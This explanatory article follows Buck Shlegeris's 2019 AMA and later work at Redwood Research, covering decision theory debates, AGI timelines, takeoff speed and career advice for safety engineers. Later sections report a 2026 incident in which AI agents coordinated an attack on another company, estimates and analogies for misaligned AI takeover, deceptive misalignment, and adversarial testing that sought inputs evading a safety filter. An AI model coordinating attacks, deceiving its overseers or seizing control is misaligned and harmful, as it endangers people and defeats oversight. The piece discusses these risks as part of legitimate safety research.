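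Johnson also pointed out that people could call MIRI cranks for similar reasons, and probably had. Shlegeris agreed that MIRI looks "kind of crankish from the outside" and that this should make people more sceptical at first. In MIRI's favour, he said that its people had been writing about AI safety since the early 2000s and that many smart people had since come to share their concern. But he conceded that this might not be a reason to trust MIRI about which research is promising, because being right that a problem exists is quite different from knowing how to solve it.

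The bet was hard to arrange because Shlegeris didn't know enough neuroscience to tell which of QRI's predictions would be surprising if its theory were false. He wanted advice from a neuroscientist he trusted. Johnson had looked for a hostile reviewer in the effective altruism community, but the only person he thought suitable wasn't available. Johnson could still give critics a prediction to test, which critics of MIRI's private research didn't have. He said the best existing method used brain scans to explain about 16 percent of the variation in how good or bad people said they felt, and he expected QRI to do much better.

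### Decision theory, a field with experts

Philosophers have studied decision theory for decades, so Shlegeris's argument about young fields doesn't apply to it. A reader was troubled that academic experts seemed sceptical of MIRI's own theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Shlegeris had read criticisms by the philosophers William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz and found them unpersuasive, though he thought Schwarz was probably right that MIRI's paper neglected earlier literature. He suspected that academics were mostly asking a different question.

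The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second, opaque box only if it predicts that the player will leave the $1,000 behind. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the player does whatever causes the best expected result. That means taking both boxes, because the predictor has already filled them and taking both always adds $1,000. Under FDT, the player chooses as if setting the output of their decision rule everywhere, including in the predictor's forecast, and so takes only the opaque box.

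Suppose the predictor is wrong 1 percent of the time. Players who always take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Those who always take both average $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

A commenter, apparently the researcher Ben Garfinkel, thought this didn't refute CDT. Philosophers usually mean CDT as a criterion of rightness, a claim about what makes a decision rational, but MIRI seemed to be discussing decision procedures, the methods an agent follows. Building an AI is a decision, and building one that takes one box will cause the predictor to put $1 million in that box. So CDT can be true and still advise against building an AI that follows CDT. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but also that people do better if they don't try to calculate it.

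The main reply, apparently from Rob Bensinger, was that a decision theory has a serious problem if following it leads an agent to abandon it. An agent that starts with CDT would change itself to cooperate with copies made after the change, but not with copies made before it. Bensinger saw no principled reason why it should matter when a copy was made.

Garfinkel answered with MacAskill's Bomb case. A predictor puts $1 million in a transparent box if it expects the player to open the box, and a bomb if it doesn't. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion times. The player sees a bomb, and can walk away unharmed. FDT still recommends opening the box, because people who always open it nearly always get $1 million. Garfinkel found this deeply irrational. It violates a principle he called "Don't Make Things Worse", under which it isn't rational to do something that will definitely make things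 worse. He did think it could be rational to take a pill beforehand that would turn the player into someone who opens the box.

Bensinger thought the Bomb case involved giving up a lot of value in nearly all possible situations to gain a little in a very rare one. In a similar case, he compared the player to a factory robot whose design works well enough 99 percent of the time to make up for the other 1 percent. Garfinkel replied that this showed only that the policy was a good one to adopt, and that whether the final act was rational depended on which principle one found more convincing. Another commenter, who thought the MIRI-style view was needed even to understand the problem, admitted that the case made that view less of a "slam-dunk".

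The discussion also left open whether MIRI could safely ignore the academics. Garfinkel thought the philosophers' question probably had little bearing on how to build AI. Bensinger thought MIRI and the philosophers were working on the same question, and that MIRI "just isn't very good at dialoguing with philosophers". If Bensinger was right, MIRI was missing relevant expertise, and Shlegeris's explanation for the lack of useful contact was wrong.

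By the end, Garfinkel and Bensinger were arguing about what "rational" means. Garfinkel said that many philosophers use it for a basic idea of what someone should do, which can't be defined in terms of preferences or success. Bensinger doubted that the word referred to anything so mysterious. But they agreed that, in practice, an AI facing Newcomb's problem should take one box.

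## AI timelines and advice on who should work on alignment

The importance of this research depends partly on how soon AGI arrives. Shlegeris wrote in the AMA that he would "probably not be working on AI safety" if he thought there was less than a 30 percent chance of AGI within 50 years.

Shlegeris expected the world to change radically over the next century whatever happened in AI, and he wanted to work on the change that would matter first. One candidate was whole brain emulation, scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. If emulation were 20 years away and AGI 200, emulated minds would have transformed the world long before AGI arrived, and people preparing for AGI now would not be planning for that changed world.

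The right threshold therefore depends on what other upheavals a person expects. Someone who expected none might reasonably work on AI safety at a 10 percent chance of AGI. This seems to explain most of the disagreement between Shlegeris and a commenter who found his remarks surprising. The commenter put the chance of AGI within 50 years only a little above 30 percent, but could think of just two other technologies that might transform the world in a century, bioengineering and nanotechnology. The commenter expected both to advance fairly slowly without much help from AI. Shlegeris thought emulation was reasonably likely too, and suspected that he expected faster progress in bioengineering. Elsewhere in the thread, though, he wondered whether he was biased towards sensationalism, and whether the world in 100 years would look much as it did in 2019.

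### Gradual or sudden

Shlegeris said he didn't know whether takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI) would be continuous or discontinuous. His toy mathematical models of AI progress mostly came out continuous. AI Impacts had also pushed him towards a slow takeoff by cataloguing technologies that improved without sudden jumps. But it sometimes seemed to him that something has to "click" before a system is smart in some important way. He felt persuaded by Christiano's arguments for a slow takeoff when he talked to Christiano, and somewhat persuaded by the opposite arguments when he talked to people at MIRI.

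Even a "slow" takeoff would be an unprecedented economic boom under the definition that Shlegeris took from Christiano. Takeoff is fast, by that definition, if the world economy doubles within one year before it has ever doubled within four. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, which is closer to the usual rate, doubling takes more than 23 years.

A gradual takeoff could also end abruptly. A commenter was surprised that Shlegeris associated slow takeoff with Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, since civilization ends fairly quickly in one of its two stories. Shlegeris replied by describing an army that wants to overthrow a president. The army's power grows a little every day until it has enough for a coup, and then the president loses control all at once. If AI follows this pattern, people could watch the danger grow for years and still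 have very little time to act at the end.

Shlegeris wasn't sure whether he would bet for or against misaligned AGI driving humans extinct within 100 years. At even odds, that suggests a probability near one half, though he never gave a figure. He also doubted that "solving the alignment problem" stated the goal clearly. With the first flight to the moon, people ask whether the rocket got there, not whether engineers had "solved" rocket alignment beforehand. For AI, he suggested, the question might be what share of the resources under AI control ends up serving human purposes.

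In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Shlegeris discussed the chances of disaster with Ryan Greenblatt, his colleague at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt put the chance of misaligned AI takeover at about 35 percent, and the chance of any catastrophic failure, including seizures of power by people, at about 50 percent. Shlegeris recalled that around 2010 he had assumed the future would be very good as long as AI didn't kill everyone. He no longer believed this. He now thought the choices that people in control would make about the future were at least as large a source of uncertainty as AI takeover.

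### What would make the work less valuable

A reader asked what evidence would persuade Shlegeris that further work on AI safety was unnecessary. Shlegeris chose to say what would make it low value compared with other things, and warned that his co-workers disagreed with many of his beliefs on the subject. He listed these situations:

- Someone has already built a superintelligence.
- There are clear plans for aligning even a superintelligence, and they need no more work to make them competitive or easy for the leading projects to adopt.
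- Humans no longer have a comparative advantage at safety research, because AI systems or emulated brains do it.
- The world is going to do enough alignment research anyway. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or companies might have to solve it in order to improve their products. People might be more reasonable than he thought. Or misaligned systems might do a lot of limited damage first, and so act as warning shots.
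- Something else is going to transform the world before AGI can.
- Something else matters even more, such as preventing futures that contain enormous suffering, or getting AI developers to coordinate.

Shlegeris would have accepted that alignment was solved if enough people he respected agreed that it was. Agreement among Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, would have been enough. That agreement is a long way off, because Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning for a global halt.

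Shlegeris said that a big slowdown in machine learning would have been a strong argument for longer timelines. Seven years later there has been no slowdown, and AI has improved so quickly that the question now is whether safety research can keep up. In a discussion with Shlegeris, Greenblatt thought interpretability was very unlikely to solve most safety problems at its historical rate of progress, especially on the timelines common at Anthropic. By Shlegeris's test, the case for working on AI safety is stronger than it was in 2019.

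Warning shots have now occurred: Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes a 2026 investigation into AI agents that had coordinated an attack on another company over several days. But Shlegeris's condition was that the world would respond with enough research, and it hasn't. The companies involved reportedly kept working on stronger models. Redwood's chief scientist and two people from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, carried out the investigation. If people still turn to small specialist organisations for help after a major incident, the world is not yet handling the problem without them.

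It is harder to say whether AI has overtaken people at safety research. Shlegeris expected this to be "pretty obvious" when it happened, which suggests he imagined a sudden change. AI has instead taken over the work piece by piece. It writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, while people still do much of the work of choosing questions and judging answers. Comparative advantage also complicates the test. Even if AI were better than people at every part of safety research, people would still be worth employing on the parts where AI's lead was smallest, as long as there wasn't enough AI labour to do everything.

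Shlegeris's experience editing the podcast suggests which parts those might be. He and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a video editor from scratch, which produced nearly all of the finished recording. Claude had a lot of trouble with one confusing piece of software, partly because it couldn't easily check its own work, and checking is also the central difficulty with deceptive misalignment.

### How to be a useful engineer

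Shlegeris's obvious advice for a software engineer was to work on something important at an organisation that needed one, such as MIRI, OpenAI's safety team or the research group Ought. He then described two broader strategies.

One was to become extremely good. Shlegeris had in mind a friend who knew about machine learning, graphics, cryptography, physics, biology and much else, and could therefore notice when a problem in one field had a better solution in another. Shlegeris didn't really know how to become like this, but he suggested writing many kinds of program from scratch, working with good programmers, and studying a new subject by writing programs about it. He thought it might be better early in a career to follow one's curiosity within computer science than to choose whatever seemed most relevant to doing good.

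Shlegeris gave a long list of programs he had learned from writing, including a compiler and a solver for electrical circuits. Another program searched for ways to combine data structures (methods of arranging information in a computer). Suppose a program keeps the same records in two structures, one good for looking up names and the other for finding the smallest item. It can read from whichever structure is faster, but it has to update both to add a record, so adding takes as long as the slower update. Shlegeris said that this now seemed obvious, but it hadn't been until he worked out exactly which question he was asking. This was practice for the kind of deconfusion that MIRI wanted from its engineers. He had learned "basically nothing useful" from a year at PayPal.

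The other strategy was to become useful in ways that most good engineers aren't. Shlegeris thought effective altruist organisations couldn't simply hire from outside the movement because outsiders were often unwilling to join a strange little project that might fold in four months, do odd jobs outside programming, or spend months learning something that might not lead to a job. They could also be harder to trust with work that nobody could supervise closely. He thought engineers who cared about the cause should try to be good at these things.

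Above all, Shlegeris recommended flexibility. He wanted people to have some savings and few commitments, so that they could usually leave a job for an important one within two months. He also wanted them to think seriously about what would change their plans. When he met someone who was flexible in both ways, he roughly doubled his forecast of their impact. That estimate is only his impression from talking to people, and as a recruiter he had an interest in candidates who could move quickly.

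Some of this advice is now outdated. Taking a Haskell job in the hope of an eventual offer from MIRI was always a gamble on a single employer, and Shlegeris felt awkward about suggesting it. MIRI has since dropped the research that needed those programmers. Coding skill is also less scarce now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. On Clearer Thinking's *Taking pleasure in being wrong* (2022), Shlegeris said he had come to think that the hard part of machine learning was the engineering needed to run experiments, though he was deliberately exaggerating the idea to test it. In the later podcast, he and Greenblatt discussed experiments that need very little engineering, such as training a language model on a single example and seeing how its answers change. Shlegeris thought the main requirement was a curious, scientific personality.

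Broad knowledge has probably kept more of its value, since someone still has to notice that a problem belongs to another field and to recognise a bad solution. Flexibility may matter more than it did, because the useful jobs change faster.

### Should students start on safety research early?

The organiser of a local group asked what to tell fairly good machine learning students who wanted to choose a direction in AI safety. Shlegeris wasn't sure they should try. It seemed to him that most safety work by such students missed the core difficulties, and he thought they might do better to get really good at machine learning first. A commenter was broadly sympathetic but made an exception for interpretability, where students could build an understanding of what happens inside models even without a plan to apply it to safety.

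Shlegeris also doubted that experienced researchers should spend much time helping amateurs. He thought the best researchers were so much more productive than others that they would usually do more good with their own work. Enough talented mathematicians and programmers became interested each year that the field could be selective. He would want more mentoring, such as weekly calls with doctoral students, only if there were extra copies of the top researchers to do it.

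His later career fits this advice only in part. In December 2021 Redwood brought around 40 people to Berkeley for three weeks of intensive machine learning, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that many of them, perhaps most, went on to work in AI safety. The training was mainly for people who already wanted to do such work, and Shlegeris acknowledged that many would have done it anyway. MATS's *Buck Shlegeris* now lists him as a mentor in a programme for people entering the field. He also regretted that Redwood hadn't begun with a month-long project where doing badly would have mattered little. His regret supports starting small research projects early, at least for people who already have the technical skills.

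### Who said no, and whom MIRI hired

The people Shlegeris most wanted at MIRI usually turned alignment down because they preferred some other important cause. But he also described four people, all more technically able than he was, who had passed up important technical work on existential risk for jobs outside effective altruism:

- One had a comfortable, highly paid job and thought it would be too inconvenient to move, though the new job would also have paid very well.
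- One thought AGI within 30 years was unlikely, and chose a job that sounded more fun and suited skills developed over several years.
- One was in the middle of a PhD.
- One wasn't sure that the movement's unusual beliefs were reasonable, and didn't feel morally obliged to give up a lucrative job for them.

Shlegeris sympathised with everyone except the first person. The person with longer timelines reasoned much as Shlegeris did with his own 30 percent threshold, but used a different estimate.

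MIRI was also turning people away. In November 2018, Shlegeris had written that MIRI would like to hire dozens of engineers but would more likely hire about ten over the next year. A year later, a reader could find only two. Shlegeris replied that the true number was around five, including some MIRI hadn't announced, so he had been "off by a factor of two".

Shlegeris had raised his standards since he started recruiting. Small differences in ability seemed to produce large differences in output, because the work was so abstract and relied on programming tools that helped people who understood them and hindered everyone else. MIRI also had few managers, so engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on. He thought MIRI could have hired people who were excellent in other ways if it had had more management. He also now preferred to offer internships or trials first, so hires came long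 after the first meeting. MIRI had expected its privacy policy to make recruitment harder too, though he didn't mention it among his reasons.

The retraining programme was even smaller, and by the time of the AMA it had given grants to study machine learning to three people, all of whom Shlegeris had met through recruiting. Two had finished, and both had reproduced the results of several papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. One then got a job in AI safety, and the other went into data science but hoped to return to safety later. These outcomes don't show whether the grants worked, because the recipients were few and hand-picked, and the one who found a safety job might have found it without a grant.

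### Advice that leaves most people out

Nearly all of this advice was for people with rare technical talent. A commenter named Aidan made a similar complaint about 80,000 Hours, whose nine recommended career paths were among the most competitive in the world. He guessed that 99 percent of people had little or no chance of succeeding in any of them. He suggested looking for easier versions of the same paths. For example, someone who couldn't join a leading effective altruist grant-maker could try to improve how an ordinary one spends its money. He also thought that people should start from the skills and contacts they already had, and that a job at the 500th most effective charity in the world would still do a lot of good.

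Brenton, who worked at 80,000 Hours, replied that the paths were broader than they looked. The AI policy path, for example, included graduate school and 161 openings on the charity's job board. Much of the charity's advice was about planning a career and was meant for people on any path. But he admitted that a concrete list of top options appeals to readers so much that they overlook the rest, and that 80,000 Hours had no great answer to this.

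Another commenter compared the movement to a football team of star strikers and would-be strikers, which would play badly without defenders and midfielders. Someone replied that if exceptional talent matters more in a striker, and nobody knows yet who has it, a club should train most of its players as strikers and choose the best. That may help the club, but many players would train for a position they never fill. Shlegeris recognised this problem. He felt "really sad" that simple messages to talented graduates made people who didn't succeed feel bad about themselves, and he didn't know what to do about it.

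### Shlegeris's own gamble

Shlegeris's route to MIRI was less decisive than his advice. He had been earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. By 2017 this seemed like a mistake to him, because he increasingly respected Open Philanthropy, which already had a great deal of money to give away. He stayed a few more months at Triplebyte, a startup where he was the first engineer, because two prominent effective altruists told him to. That May MIRI offered him an internship, but he would have had to quit his job to take it. A few months later he quit anyway, studied machine learning and did some volunteer interviewing for MIRI.

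Shlegeris tried to work out from published writing whether MIRI's research directions were good, and later thought he had done "a pretty bad job". After MIRI offered him a permanent position, he first did a month-long trial with Paul Christiano at OpenAI. He learned a lot but wasn't great at the work, and OpenAI told him to learn more machine learning and reapply if he wanted to. He then joined MIRI, still without a strong independent view of its research.

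A reader asked Shlegeris to imagine that in 2040 he thought his current work had been a big mistake. He said he often had two conflicting thoughts. One was that he was unusually well placed to help MIRI and couldn't quickly settle his doubts about its research, so he should stop worrying and get on with it. The other was that he wasn't sure the research was good, so perhaps he should spend more time checking. He called working on MIRI's approach a gamble that would seem reasonable in hindsight however it turned out, though he expected to feel like an idiot if he lost.

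MIRI's leaders lost confidence in that research the following year. Discussing the state of the field when Redwood began, Shlegeris said in the 2026 podcast with Greenblatt that MIRI had "kind of given up on" the big project he had worked on there. His Redwood Research staff profile, *Buck Shlegeris*, dates his work there from mid-2021 and lists him as the current chief executive.

At Redwood he worked on two of the four components he had hoped in 2019 might together prevent deceptive misalignment. The first project was a form of adversarial training. The team tried to build a filter that would reliably stop a language model from including an injury when it continued a story, while contractors searched for passages that would get past it. The filter became somewhat more robust but was still far from perfect, and Redwood later apologised for overstating the results.

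The team then turned to interpretability and found a way to score how well an explanation accounts for what a network does. Several published explanations scored poorly. Greenblatt studied how small models choose between "is" and "was" and found many small rules with no simple description. Larger models may differ, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt became much more pessimistic about interpretability than many others in the field. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should have skipped interpretability and thought harder about how AI development was likely to go. Redwood has since looked for safety measures that are fairly easy to carry out but that AI companies might otherwise neglect.
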